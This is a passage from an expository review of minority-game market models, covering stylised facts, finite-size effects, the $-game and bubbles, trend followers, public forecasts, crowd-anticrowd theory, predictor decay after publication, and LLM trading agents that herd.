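In real markets β is near 3, and De Martino and Marsili give a range of 2 to 4. The game can match this value but does not predict it, because β changes continuously with the number of speculators and with ε. Challet and Marsili ask why real markets should settle where β is about 3.

Two runs with the same settings can also behave differently. In *Stylized facts in minority games with memory*, Challet, Marsili and De Martino ran 50 games at each setting for 10 million rounds. Even near the transition, only some games had fat tails or clustered volatility, while others had normally distributed returns. A small change in the initial scores could turn one kind of run into the other. If real markets worked like this, some would lack fat tails and clustered volatility, but nearly all have both.

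The cause is that old results never lose weight in the scores. If speculators gradually forget old results, the initial scores stop mattering, but the fluctuations also change. They are small and normally distributed at first, and large ones return only after a time much longer than the speculators' memory. In a market with 1,600 speculators and 32 patterns, the largest imbalances were then proportional to the number of speculators. At any given time they all followed the same pattern, but that pattern changed occasionally. Memory that is too short destroys the power-law tails and cuts off the long correlations in volatility.

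### What happens in larger markets

The simulations behind the first two rows of the table are small, with about 570 speculators and 28 patterns in one and about 1,800 speculators and nine patterns in the other. If the market grows while the number of speculators per pattern and ε stay the same, returns become normally distributed and the clustering disappears, so physicists call the fat tails and clustering finite-size effects. The range of ε in which large fluctuations occur shrinks in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the market's size, so a market with 16 times as many traders has a range half as wide. Even at this slow rate, a market with millions of traders would need a very small ε to produce large fluctuations, and nothing in the game reduces ε as the market grows.

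Other market models also lose their stylised facts when the number of traders becomes very large. *Minimal Agent Based Model for Financial Markets I* (2008) explains why this happens in a well-known model by Lux and Marchesi, whose traders switch between following trends and trading on fundamental value.

One reply is that the number of traders who matter is small. *Imitation and contrarian behavior* describes an argument by Stauffer that if such models are right, perhaps a hundred large investors dominate the market and the millions of small ones hardly count. Alfi, Cristelli and colleagues (2008), in *Mechanisms of Self-Organization and Finite Size Effects*, add that traders who always act together count as a single trader in such a model. This is reasonable, since a thousand funds that follow the same rule do not place independent orders. But the model then depends on an effective number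 of traders, which is much harder to measure than the actual number, and Alfi and colleagues leave its estimation as an open problem.

Alfi and colleagues also propose that markets adjust their own size. In their model, which is not a minority game, traders switch between betting that the price will return to its fundamental value and following trends, partly by imitating one another. With 50 traders, these switches are too fast to produce realistic prices, and with 5,000, nearly everyone bets on fundamental value and the price hardly moves. Bursts of trend following appear at around 500. They then let traders enter when the price had varied a lot over the last 1,000 or so rounds and leave when it had varied little. Markets that started with 50 and with 1,000 traders both ended up near 500.

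This shows that entry and exit can keep a market at the size where stylised facts occur, but the result depends on the thresholds at which traders consider variation large. When Alfi and colleagues set the thresholds too low, the market grew until it was large and calm, and remained so. When they set them too high, everyone left. They reject both outcomes as unrealistic, which amounts to choosing the thresholds by their result. For the grand canonical game, the safest conclusion is that a market of a few hundred independent speculators can produce the stylised facts near its transition. Whether a large stock market resembles such a small one must be tested separately against data.

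### Speculators whose wealth changes

Trading volume also varies if successful speculators trade more. In *From Minority Games to real markets* (2000), Challet and colleagues gave each speculator some capital and had them invest a fixed fraction of it in every round. Gains and losses were proportional to A divided by the trading volume. If buyers account for 60% of the volume and sellers for 40%, this ratio is 0.2. A buyer who has €100 and invests 10% of it then loses €2, and a seller who invests the same amount gains €2. Producers always invest the same amount. Without them, the speculators would gradually lose everything.

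Changes in speculators' capital can also remove predictable price moves. A speculator whose table exploits a regularity grows richer and places larger orders, which weaken the regularity. With enough speculators per pattern, wealth settles into a distribution for which buying and selling balance after every pattern, and the price stops moving. With fewer speculators, the price keeps moving. Returns are normally distributed far from the transition between these two regimes and have increasingly fat tails close to it, where the speculators' share of total wealth is also largest.

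Near the transition, the correlation between the sizes of price moves decayed as a power of the time between them, with an exponent of 0.64. Volatility therefore clusters in this model, but the clustering fades faster than in real markets, for which Galla and colleagues report exponents of 0.1 to 0.3.

The model with changing wealth helps to answer an objection to the grand canonical game. Galla and colleagues point out that when more people trade, the market may also become more liquid. Suppose the number of active traders rises from 400 to 1,600 and each buys or sells at random. The typical imbalance between buyers and sellers doubles from 20 to 40. If liquidity is constant, the typical price move also doubles. But if liquidity grows in proportion to the number of traders, the typical move halves, from 20/400 to 40/1,600, so high volume makes the market calmer. Challet and Marsili keep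 liquidity constant, so their version is open to this objection. In the model with changing wealth, the return is already divided by volume, and fat tails still appear.

### Scores that wander

Bouchaud, Giardina and Mézard, in *On a universal mechanism for long ranged volatility correlations*, propose an explanation of volatility clustering that does not require many traders to enter at once. In a nearly efficient market, no strategy makes a steady profit, so each strategy's score behaves like a random walk. A trader choosing between an active strategy and staying out switches whenever one score overtakes the other. The time between switches is therefore the time a random walk takes to return to its starting point, which has no typical length. Spells of activity or inactivity that last four times as long are only eight times rarer, so many spells are short but a few last very long.

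If activity depends on such spells, the average squared change in the number of active traders should grow in proportion to the square root of the time between two measurements, so an interval four times as long should double it. The growth eventually stops because market impact keeps the scores from drifting too far apart.

Bouchaud and colleagues found this square-root law in a minority game with 501 traders who could stay out. It held throughout the phase in which anyone traded, not only near the transition. They compared the game with the daily number of trades in S&P 500 futures from 1985 to 1998, which followed the same law for intervals of up to about 50 days. The volatility of 17 stock indices also agreed with the game. They obtained these matches by rescaling both axes and adding a constant for trades made for other reasons, such as news. A statistical model of volatility without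 any traders fitted the index data almost as well.

Their derivation gives the same law whether traders decide independently or all together, but the size of the effect differs. If 10,000 traders are each active half the time, independently of one another, about 5,000 are active at any moment, with a standard deviation of only 50, or 1%. Changes this small could hardly account for the difference between calm and turbulent months. So wandering scores can explain why busy periods last, but something has to coordinate the traders to make those periods noticeably busy. The argument also does not explain why individual returns have fat tails.

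### Markets that forget rare patterns

In the crowded minority game, large fluctuations arise because coordination breaks down. In *Unstable Price Dynamics as a Result of Information Absorption in Speculative Markets*, Patzelt and Pawelzik (2012) argue that they can also arise because coordination works too well. Each trader in their model has one fixed table, some money and some shares. In every round, each trader either spends a fixed fraction of their money or sells the same fraction of their shares, at a price that clears the market. As in the earlier model with changing wealth, traders who go against the majority gain the most, and their growing orders reduce predictable price changes.

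With random patterns, this process shrinks returns until only small, normally distributed moves remain. If there are at least two speculators per pattern and no producers, the price can stop moving completely. Two are needed because wealth cannot be negative, so each trader can offset an imbalance in only one direction.

When the patterns come instead from the market's own price record, average returns still shrink, but occasional very large ones remain. In a simulation with 1,024 speculators and 512 patterns, the distribution of returns was close to that of the daily changes in the Dow Jones index since 1900. The sizes of price changes also stayed correlated for the equivalent of more than two years, as they do in the index.

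In Patzelt and Pawelzik's explanation of the large moves, the price record runs for a while through only some of the possible patterns, and wealth shifts until buying and selling balance after each of them. The remaining price changes are then so small that a tiny disturbance can decide whether the next one is up or down. This can lead to a pattern that has not come up for a long time. Because wealth has adjusted to the recent patterns, buying and selling may be far out of balance after this one, making the price jump.

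In their simulations, returns were indeed larger the longer a pattern had been absent. To test the explanation, they also drew patterns at random but made some much rarer than others. Returns were again larger after long-absent patterns, which supports the idea that the market loses its adaptation to rare patterns. It also means that the price record matters mainly because it makes some patterns rare, and that outside news with both common and rare forms could have a similar effect.

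This mechanism cannot explain the fat tails in Challet and Marsili's game, where all patterns are equally common. The two models also differ in what happens during a large move. In the grand canonical game, many speculators enter together, so the number of active traders should surge. In Patzelt and Pawelzik's model, everyone already trades in every round, and the jump comes from a mismatch between the traders' wealth and the current pattern. One could check trading records for a surge in participation, but finding one would not confirm the grand canonical explanation, because news can also bring many traders into the market at once. Patzelt and Pawelzik's explanation is harder to test. They acknowledge that one would first have to identify the information that traders in a given market react to, and then check whether large price changes follow kinds of information that have not occurred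 for a long time.

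## Trend followers, the $-game and bubbles

A bubble is a long rise in price that keeps attracting buyers because the price has been rising. *Heuristics in experiments with infinitely large strategy spaces* (2020) points out that the minority game's payoff prevents trends and makes price moves reverse, so the game works against bubbles. Letting traders stay out, as in the grand canonical game, changes the size of price moves but keeps the minority payoff. A model of bubbles needs a different payoff, at least for some traders or some of the time.

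### The payoff of the $-game

In 2003, Andersen and Sornette objected that traders compete for money, not for a place in the minority. An order earns money only through later price moves, so they replaced the payoff −a(t)A(t) with a(t)A(t+1). This rewards traders for buying just before a round in which buyers outnumber sellers. They named this version the $-game.

The table compares the two payoffs for a trader who buys. The price starts at €100, and each unit of excess demand moves it by €1.

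| Round | A | Price after the round | Minority-game payoff for buying | $-game payoff for buying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | €101 | −1 | +3 |
| 2 | +3 | €104 | −3 | +5 |
| 3 | +5 | €109 | −5 | +1 |
| 4 | +1 | €110 | −1 | −3 |
| 5 | −3 | €107 | +3 | known after round 6 |

A strategy that prescribes buying in all five rounds scores −7 in the minority game. In the $-game, its first four orders score +6, which equals the profit in euros of a trader who buys one share at €101 in round 1 and still holds it at €107. A strategy that always sells scores +7 in the minority game, but a trader who follows it and sells a borrowed share at €101 has lost €6 when the price reaches €107.

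The two payoffs favor the same order only when the price is about to reverse. In round 4, just before the fall, selling earns one point in the minority game and three in the $-game. Andersen and Sornette conclude that a trader should oppose the majority at peaks and troughs and join it in between. To do this, the trader must forecast both the price move that sets the price of the order and the one after it.

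In a minority game run with 501 traders, the best scorer consistently did badly in money, while the worst did relatively well. This was a single example, but it shows that a high score in the minority game does not guarantee a profit.

### The stubborn majority and the market maker

In Andersen and Sornette's first simulations, traders could buy or sell another share in every round, however many they already held. The price always went to infinity or zero within a few tens or hundreds of rounds. Once buyers outnumber sellers for a while, the price rises, strategies that prescribe buying gain points, and their users keep buying. Andersen and Sornette call these traders a "stubborn majority". Li and Savit found the same lock-in when they rewarded traders for anticipating the next majority. Jefferies and Johnson warn that payoffs that look reasonable for an individual trader can make a model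 market unstable.

The market maker supplies the extra shares and loses money on them as the price rises. Whether the traders can collect that money depends on how the market maker sets the price. Suppose buyers outnumber sellers by one for three rounds, then sellers outnumber buyers by one for three more. As a group, the traders buy three shares and then sell them. The table compares two pricing rules.

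| Market maker responds to | Prices while the group buys | Prices while it sells | Paid | Received | Group's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess demand only | €101, €102, €103 | €102, €101, €100 | €306 | €303 | −€3 |
| Excess demand and inventory | €101, €103, €106 | €108, €109, €109 | €310 | €326 | +€16 |

Under the first rule, the group has a paper gain of €3 after three rounds, but selling pushes the price back down and turns the gain into a loss. The second rule, the inventory correction mentioned earlier, comes from *From market games to real-world markets*, by Jefferies, Hart and colleagues. Here it raises the price by €1 per round for each share the market maker is short. The price therefore keeps rising even after the traders start to sell, and the group leaves with a real profit. So a rule meant to limit the market maker's risk also lets a coordinated group exploit the market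 maker. In Andersen and Sornette's simulations, the price ran away under both rules.

They compare these runaway prices to the booms before the crash of 1929 and in technology shares in the late 1990s, when investors could borrow against gains they had not yet realized. They expect some limit to stop such a boom eventually, often catastrophically. The version with unlimited positions has no such limit, so it models the growth of a bubble but not its end.

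In a second set of simulations, each trader could hold only one position, either owning one share or owing one. A trader who already owned a share and got another signal to buy kept it. A majority that stayed on the same side therefore added nothing to excess demand after its first orders, and could push the price only indirectly, through the market maker's attempts to restore the inventory. With memories of eight or ten rounds, prices now looked realistic, with fat tails and volatility clustering, and the market maker's wealth grew almost steadily.

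Whether the traders or the market maker wins depends on the length of the traders' memory. Andersen and Sornette simulated 101 traders with five strategies each, 100 times for every memory length. The traders always gained at the market maker's expense when they remembered one round, and always lost to the market maker when they remembered 11. The results suggest that in long games the change is sharp and occurs near a memory of nine rounds (m = 9), or about five patterns per trader.

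One reason is that a trend must last m rounds before traders see the same pattern repeatedly. With m = 1, a single rise produces the pattern "rise", and everyone whose table prescribes buying after it can keep buying. With m = 9, the pattern keeps changing until the price has risen nine times in a row, and a table that prescribes buying after one of these patterns may prescribe selling after the next. Traders then change sides often, and each order moves the price against them. Even so, some traders made steady profits while the group as a whole lost money.

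### The reply from minority-game researchers

Ferreira and Marsili object that the $-game scores a trader who buys on the next price move, as if the trader then sold the share at the new price, even though the trader does not have to sell it. In their simulations with a memory of five rounds, the $-game behaved like a majority game. Successive price moves tended to go in the same direction, H was positive at every α, and most traders stuck to one strategy.

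In their simulations described earlier, which forced players to close each position after one round, price moves tended to reverse instead. Under the same rule, they also mixed $-game players with players who used the minority or the majority payoff, and volatility resembled that of whichever game the other players were playing. However, a trader who must sell after one round cannot ride a bubble. These simulations show that the holding period matters, but not that the minority payoff is generally right.

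Challet points out another inconsistency. Every $-game player trades in every round, so A(t+1) includes the player's own next order. If a trader buys in two consecutive rounds and the other 100 traders split evenly in the second, the trader's second purchase makes A(t+1) equal to +1, which earns a point for the first purchase.

De Martino and Marsili reply more broadly. They consider single-order payoffs inadequate in all of these games and match each game to a market regime. Bubbles should resemble majority games, and other periods should resemble minority games. They thus concede much of Andersen and Sornette's objection, since the minority game no longer describes how traders make money in general. Their reply also does not explain what moves a market from one regime to the other.

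### Fixed shares of trend followers

The simplest market with both contrarians and trend followers has no patterns. As in the earlier model of learning speed, traders adjust their inclination to buy after each round at a rate Γ. After a surplus of buyers, contrarians become less inclined to buy and trend followers more inclined. If a share f of the traders are trend followers and all traders start without a preference, each round multiplies a small imbalance by 1 − Γ(1 − 2f). The table shows the outcome for 1,000 traders and Γ = 2.5.

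| Trend followers | Factor per round | A in the long run | σ² | H | Average of A(t)A(t+1), divided by N² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.5 | alternates between about +710 and −710 | 505,000 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 20% | −0.5 | fluctuates around 0 | a few thousand | 0 | about 0 |
| 60% | +1.5 | +200 in every round, or −200 in every round | 40,000 | 40,000 | +0.04 |
| 100% | +3.5 | +1,000 in every round, or −1,000 in every round | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | +1 |

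A few trend followers can thus calm a market of contrarians who react too fast, because they offset part of the overreaction. Challet and Galla give the condition for stability as Γ(1 − 2f) < 2, which here requires more than 10% trend followers. (De Martino and Marsili's review has 1 instead of 2, which does not match their own graph.) If trend followers make up more than 50% of the market, a trend starts and never ends.

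Suppose the price is rising in the market with 60% trend followers. All 600 trend followers buy and all 400 contrarians sell. Both groups gain points in every round, the trend followers for being in the majority and the contrarians for being in the minority. The contrarians lose money by selling as the price keeps rising, but they continue because they are still gaining points.

When patterns are random and each trader has two tables, contrarians' choices of table lower H, while trend followers' choices raise it. If all traders are trend followers, each ends up with one fixed table, so the same pattern always produces the same imbalance and σ² equals H. De Martino and Marsili explain that a large part of the market may then rush to buy, or to sell, whenever one particular pattern appears. Such a rush requires many traders per pattern, sufficiently different tables and an initial bias toward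 that pattern.

De Martino, Giardina and Mosetti calculated the cases between these extremes in *Statistical mechanics of the mixed majority-minority game with random external information*. When trend followers make up less than half of the market, an unpredictable phase exists, but reaching it takes more traders per pattern as the share of trend followers grows. The phase disappears when they make up half. Above one half, H is positive at every α, volatility rises sharply, and a growing part of it is predictable.

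Li and Savit instead mixed the two games over time, rewarding the majority in a randomly chosen fraction of rounds and the minority in the rest. The typical minority-game curve, with its dip in volatility, persisted until that fraction rose to slightly below one half. This boundary is nearly the same as in games where the traders differ but the rule stays fixed.

In Challet and Galla's simulations of traders who use patterns, the autocorrelation of returns stayed close to zero whatever the share of trend followers. Only the correlation between successive occurrences of the same pattern changed, fading as trend followers replaced contrarians. The near absence of autocorrelation in real returns therefore does not reveal whether trend followers or contrarians dominate.

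### When traders switch with the size of the move

With fixed shares, the market without patterns either has no lasting trend or has one that never stops. De Martino, Giardina and colleagues, in *Generalized minority games with adaptive trend-followers and contrarians*, let the size of the imbalance decide which side wins. They assume that traders look for trends while the market is calm and turn cautious when price moves become large. If x = A/√N, a buyer's payoff is

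x − εx³

and a seller's is the same with the opposite sign. The constant ε determines how large an imbalance must be before the minority wins. With 10,000 traders and ε = 1, the limit is 100. A buyer earns 0.375 points if A = 50, but loses 6 if A = 200.

At small ε, the market behaves like a majority game. Volatility equals H and exceeds the coin-tossing level, and successive returns are positively correlated. As ε grows, volatility can fall below that level, and returns become negatively correlated, first in markets with many traders per pattern. In markets with very many patterns per trader, H drops abruptly from N to N/2 at ε ≈ 0.37. A simple estimate gives a similar value of ε = 1/3. If A is normally distributed, the cubic term outweighs the linear one on average once 3εσ²/N exceeds 1, which for σ² = N means ε > 1/3.

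Even at very large ε, De Martino and colleagues found no phase in which H is zero. A likely reason is that the payoff then depends on the cube of A, which can average zero when A itself does not. For example, the cubes of eight imbalances of +1 and one of −2 add up to zero, but the imbalances themselves add up to +6.

Between the two extremes, with ε = 1 and 20 traders per pattern, the market was erratic most of the time but had quiet periods in which small imbalances added up to a trend. Trends form because traders who join the majority win when imbalances are small, and they end when an imbalance grows large enough for the contrarian side to win. Large imbalances appeared when one particular pattern came up, and that pattern changed over time. Extreme returns were more common than in a normal distribution but did not follow the power law seen in real markets.

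The model by Tedeschi and colleagues switches between the two payoffs at a fixed threshold. With random patterns, raising the threshold increased both σ² and H and turned the correlation of returns from negative to positive. With the real price record and many traders per pattern, even a low threshold produced a positive correlation.

In one such run, the market alternated between calm and turbulent periods. Trend followers dominated the calm periods, when the price drifted in one direction and the record contained only a few patterns. Contrarians dominated the turbulent periods, when all patterns were about equally common. (De Martino and Marsili's review, unlike the original article, assigns the calm periods to contrarians.) Chance events triggered the switches between periods, which varied greatly in length. Volatility clustered even though every trader placed an order of the same size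 in every round.

These trends differ from the runaway prices of the $-game. In a market of 547 traders, the calming effect already appeared when traders followed the majority only at the smallest possible imbalance, a single order. Such a trend is a slow drift with unusually low volatility, more like the quiet beginning of a boom than a buying frenzy. Its end also depends on a threshold the modelers chose. Tedeschi and colleagues suggest letting the threshold respond to market conditions, but their model keeps it fixed.

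### Scoring the purchase and the sale together

Challet's model of speculation between patterns avoids the choice between one-round payoffs. In the version Challet simulated, each trader recognizes two patterns and may hold a position from an appearance of the first to the next appearance of the second. The trader records the average price change per round over this interval. If this average exceeds a minimum, ε, in either direction, the trader bets that the trend will continue, by buying or selling short. The gain or loss on each trade depends on both the purchase price and the sale price.

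Bubbles start in this model when an early rise in price makes the average return look positive to every trader. They all buy, but each may hold only one share, so the price stops rising once they all own one. If ε is zero, the price stays at that level, because the past average return remains positive and nobody wants to sell.

If ε is positive, every round without a rise lowers the average. With 1,000 traders, the price can rise by at most 1,000 units, so by round 100,000 the average is at most 0.01 per round. If ε = 0.01, traders start to leave by then and the price falls back. In Challet's simulations, the time until traders withdrew grew roughly in proportion to N/ε when ε was small and they measured their market impact correctly. Traders who misjudged their impact stayed longer and caused larger price fluctuations. Eventually everyone left, since there was nothing predictable to exploit.

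Speculators kept trading only when Challet added producers and made some patterns more likely than others to come after a given one. Adding more speculators then had much the same effects as it does in the minority game with producers.

Challet therefore proposes a different reading of the minority game, in which traders compete to exploit predictable price moves. A then measures how far traders underexploit or overexploit an opportunity, rather than the price change, so reversals in A are no objection to the game. This reading supports the game's conclusions about producers and speculators, but it weakens direct comparisons between the distributions of A and of real returns.

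*Development of an agent-based speculation game for higher reproducibility* (Katahira, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes a more detailed model in which players make complete round trips, closing one position before they open another. Each of the 1,000 players can buy, sell or do nothing. Wealthier players place larger orders, and new players replace those who can no longer afford the smallest one. The price record has five categories (large rise, small rise, no change, small fall and large fall), so a strategy with a memory of five rounds covers 5⁵ = 3,125 patterns.

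With one set of parameters, the model reproduced 10 of the 11 stylised facts that Katahira and colleagues tested. But players calculate their profits from a simplified price, in which a large move counts as 2 and a small one as 1. If the actual price rises by 4, then by 40, and then falls by 1, a player who held a share throughout records a gain of 3 instead of 43. Katahira and colleagues report that no player could make a profit when strategies were scored on the actual price. They update players' wealth by the simplified gains and assume that money from outside the model covers the difference. The model therefore shows that round trips are compatible with realistic price statistics, but it does not explain how speculators earn enough to stay in the market.

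## What happens when many traders use the same forecast

Players of the minority game draw their tables at random, so large groups seldom hold the same one. Real traders can end up with the same forecast because they can read the same research, buy the same data and run the same software. A forecast becomes less valuable as more traders act on it, and beyond a certain number of users, they lose money. That number depends on the size of the imbalance the forecast predicts and on whether its users all take the same side.

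### Can a public forecast be correct?

A public forecast of the minority side fails for the same reason as a shared forecast in the El Farol problem. If all 101 players believe it, they all choose the side it names, which makes that side the majority. A secret forecast could still be right.

Some economists once suspected that all public forecasts of social events had this problem. *Reflexive Prediction* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1965) describes the reason. A forecaster who adjusts a forecast for people's reaction provokes a new reaction, which requires another adjustment, and so on. *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), by the same two economists, had already proved that a correct public forecast can exist. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) sets out their argument. Let P be the announced price and R(P) the price that results once people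 have reacted. The forecast is correct if R(P) = P. Such a price exists if R is bounded and continuous, with continuous meaning that a small change in the forecast changes the result only slightly.

For example, suppose farmers decide how much wheat to plant after hearing a price forecast. If the forecast is zero, they plant little and the price turns out to be €20. Each extra euro in the forecast leads them to plant more, which lowers the actual price by €1.50, until the price reaches zero. A forecast of €10 therefore produces a price of €5, but a forecast of €8 produces a price of €8 and is correct. The actual price is above a forecast of zero and below a forecast of €20, so if it changes continuously with the forecast, the two must be equal somewhere in between.

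The forecaster won't find €8 by trial and error. Replacing the €10 forecast with the resulting price of €5 produces a price of €12.50, and announcing €12.50 produces a price of €1.25. Grunberg and Modigliani say their theorem doesn't rely on such a sequence settling down. The forecaster has to solve the equation instead, and Palacio-Vera points out that this requires knowing how people react and how far they believe the forecast. In a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

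The binary game lacks the continuity that the theorem requires, because there is no forecast between "buyers" and "sellers" and the players' reaction jumps from everyone buying to everyone selling. The forecaster can restore continuity by announcing the probability that the sellers will win, if each of the 101 players then sells with that probability. If the forecaster announces 55%, about 56 players sell on average, so the sellers win only about 16% of the time. The only correct announcement is 50%, which gives nobody an advantage.

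Differences between people can also make the reaction gradual. Palacio-Vera's model contains "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, but they disagree about how many others are too many, so a slightly higher forecast changes only a few of their decisions. In the minority game, by contrast, every player has the same threshold of one half. Palacio-Vera's model also contains "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecast, the forecast is self-fulfilling.

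### How many traders one forecast can support

A forecast can remain profitable when only part of the market uses it. Suppose buyers outnumber sellers by 20 on average after a certain pattern, and k newcomers who know this all sell whenever the pattern appears. If the other traders don't change their orders, mean excess demand falls to 20 − k. With the payoff −aA, each newcomer then earns 20 − k points on average, and the group earns k(20 − k).

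| Newcomers who sell | Mean excess demand | Points for each newcomer | Points for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| 5 | 15 | 15 | 75 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 15 | 5 | 5 | 75 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | −5 | −5 | −125 |

The group earns the most with 10 sellers. An eleventh would earn 9 points but reduce the earnings of each of the other ten by a point, so the group's total would fall to 99. Individual newcomers still gain by joining, up to the nineteenth. With 20 sellers the forecast no longer gives an advantage, and with 25 it points to the wrong side.

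A fund that had the forecast to itself would therefore place 10 orders and leave half the imbalance. If four funds have the forecast and each chooses its most profitable number of orders given what the others do, each places four, and together they earn 64 points. With 19 such funds, each places one order, and together they earn 19 points. Competition removes the predictable move because each fund ignores the losses its orders impose on the others.

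Users of the forecast may not notice when too many of them are trading on it. If A has a standard deviation of 32 after the pattern, as it would with 1,001 coin-tossing traders, a mean of 20 is two standard errors from zero after about 10 occurrences of the pattern, while a mean of 2 takes about 1,000. Data from before the newcomers arrived would also still show a profit of 20 points per order. In the full game, the limit is less exact because other speculators react to the newcomers' orders and offset part of their impact.

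### Crowds and anticrowds

Crowd–anticrowd theory, which Johnson, Hart and Hui developed in *Crowd effects and volatility in markets with competing agents* (1999), explains a market's volatility by counting the traders who act alike (see Chong, Khor and Ismady, *Crowded at the Frontier*, 2026). Every strategy table has an opposite, whose users buy whenever the original's users sell. The users of a table are a crowd, and the users of its opposite are the anticrowd. Their orders cancel one for one, so only the difference in size between the two groups affects the price.

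If n traders use a table and n′ use its opposite, the pair contributes n − n′ orders to one side or the other. Tables from different pairs agree about half of the time, so on average their contributions neither reinforce nor offset one another. Volatility is then the sum over all pairs:

σ² = Σ (n − n′)²

With 100 traders, this gives the following results:

- If all 100 use the same table, σ² is 100² = 10,000.
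- If 60 use a table and 40 its opposite, σ² is 20² = 400.
- If ten groups of 10 use unrelated tables, σ² is 10 × 10² = 1,000.
- If everyone uses a different, unrelated table, σ² is 100, as with coin tossing.

The theory explains the shape of the volatility curve. When there are few patterns, many traders own the table with the best score, while hardly anyone uses its opposite, which has the worst score. This creates a large crowd without an anticrowd. When there are very many patterns, almost no two traders own similar tables, so each crowd has only one trader. Between these extremes, crowds and anticrowds are of similar size and largely cancel.

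By the same arithmetic, 20 traders who act on one forecast add 400 to σ² if their orders are unrelated to everyone else's, compared with 20 if they act independently. This contribution is the same whether the group always takes the same side after a given pattern or switches sides each time, so it can't be used to tell whether the resulting moves are predictable.

### Stock predictors after publication

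In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) tested what happens to the returns from trading on a forecast after an academic journal publishes it. They took 97 variables that earlier studies had found to predict which shares would do better than others, and measured the returns of portfolios based on each variable during the original study's data period, between then and publication, and after publication. Compared with the first period, returns were 26% lower in the second and 58% lower in the third. A portfolio that originally earned 1% a month would thus earn 0.74% and then 0.42%.

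The 26% decline is their upper limit for the effect of overfitting, which occurs when researchers test many variables and select some that worked only by chance. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who learned of the predictor from the publication and traded on it, like the newcomers in the capacity example.

Some of their evidence fits both explanations. Returns declined more for predictors with higher original returns, which could mean that these predictors attracted more traders or had benefited from more luck. Other findings point to trading. Returns were higher for portfolios concentrated in illiquid shares and in shares with high company-specific risk, where exploiting a predictor is costly. The 2013 version of the article reports that, after publication, a predictor's portfolio moved more closely with the portfolios of other published predictors. One would expect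 this if the same investors were trading on all of them, but not from overfitting alone.

In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) question how much of the decline in a predictor's returns is due to publication. They generated about 29,000 ratios from company accounts without any theory and selected those that had predicted returns in the same periods as 200 published predictors. After those periods, the published predictors kept 53% of their original returns and the selected ratios 51%. Most of the decline therefore seems to happen whether or not a journal publishes the predictor.

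Luck is not the only alternative explanation. Investors can search company accounts too, and the best mined ratios covered themes such as investment and share issuance, which academics published later. The strongest groups of ratios in data from 1963 to 1980 kept their full average return from 1981 to 2004, but after that they earned only about 40% as much as before 1981. Returns due to chance should have disappeared right after 1980, so the late decline suggests that the market changed. Chen and colleagues mention that others have attributed the change to the rise of the internet and to learning from academic research.

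*Why and how systematic strategies decay* compares the explanations using the Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk. The year of publication alone explains 30% of the variation in how much predictors decline, and newer predictors decline more. That fits both growing competition and a more intensive search for lucky results. The other important variables, such as the number of operations needed to calculate a predictor, suggest overfitting. Trading on published forecasts probably explains part of the decline, but 32 percentage points is not a firm estimate of that part.

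### Stronger and weaker AI models in one market

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could give traders a shared forecast on a larger scale. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of trading systems based on these models, describes a study in which the models' ratings of news headlines predicted the next day's share returns. The ratings became less predictive as more people used such models.

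Chong and colleagues used the minority game to ask how many traders can use the better of two models before its advantage disappears. Their calculation follows a single information pattern:

1. After this pattern, the weaker models lean toward one side, say buying. Each buys with probability ½ + ε, so its average order is +2ε.
2. The stronger models detect the lean and sell with probability q, so their average order is −(2q − 1).
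3. If a share f of all traders use the stronger model, the mean excess demand per trader is 2ε(1 − f) − (2q − 1)f.
4. This is zero at f* = 2ε/(2ε + 2q − 1).

With ε = 0.1 and q = 0.8, f* is 0.25. In a market of 1,000 traders, on average, the 750 traders with weaker models place 150 more buy orders than sell orders, and the 250 with stronger models place 150 more sell orders than buy orders. A more reliable model reaches its limit at a smaller share of traders, so if q rises to 1, f* falls to about 0.17.

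Beyond f*, the outcome depends on whether the stronger models coordinate. Suppose they make up half of a very large market. If they "herd" by all following the same rule every round, they become the majority and lose 0.6 points per round on average, while the weaker models gain 0.2. If they "share" the minority side as well as possible, some of them buy so that selling remains the minority choice. They then gain 0.2 points per round on average, and the weaker models lose 0.2. Under sharing, a higher q no longer increases the gain, because the weaker models' lean toward one side limits how many traders can win.

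Chong and colleagues tested this with 11 players, using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as the stronger model and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the weaker one. The players saw the last three winning sides and their own recent choices and results, but did not know which models the others used. Each game lasted 100 rounds, and only the last 50 counted. The table shows the stronger model's average payoff minus the weaker model's, next to three predictions for 11 players. In the "Common rule" column, the stronger models all follow one rule that ignores the weaker models' lean.

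| Stronger models | Measured advantage | Herding | Common rule | Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.01 | +0.10 |
| 2 | −0.02 | +0.02 | −0.05 | +0.23 |
| 3 | −0.04 | −0.06 | −0.11 | +0.21 |
| 6 | −0.33 | −0.30 | −0.28 | +0.36 |

The results are close to the herding prediction and far from the sharing prediction. The formula gives f* ≈ 0.14 from separate estimates of ε and q, and the measured advantage disappeared at a share of about 0.13. This agreement is weak evidence, because with so little data the prediction could lie anywhere between 0.07 and 0.25.

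Even the single stronger model lost 0.13 points per round, though its opponents lost more. When all 11 players used the stronger model, each lost 0.40 points per round, compared with 0.26 when all used the weaker one and about 0.25 if all were to choose by coin toss.

It is less clear whether the stronger model detects the weaker models' lean. If six of 11 players act alike, they are in the majority and lose whichever side they choose, so a shared rule explains their loss equally well. The two explanations differ most when there is a single stronger model, but its measured advantage of 0.11 has a standard error of 0.13, which is too large to tell them apart. The stronger models opposed the lean in 54% of cases, compared with an expected 60% if they detected it and 50% if they did not.

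In theory, the stronger models could share the gains instead of herding if each made some of its choices at random, independently of the others. In the example with f* = 0.25, if these models make up half of the market, each would have to replace slightly more than two-thirds of its choices with coin tosses to keep an advantage. If they make up 80%, each would have to replace about 92%. A fixed rate of coin tossing only raises the market share at which the advantage turns into a loss.

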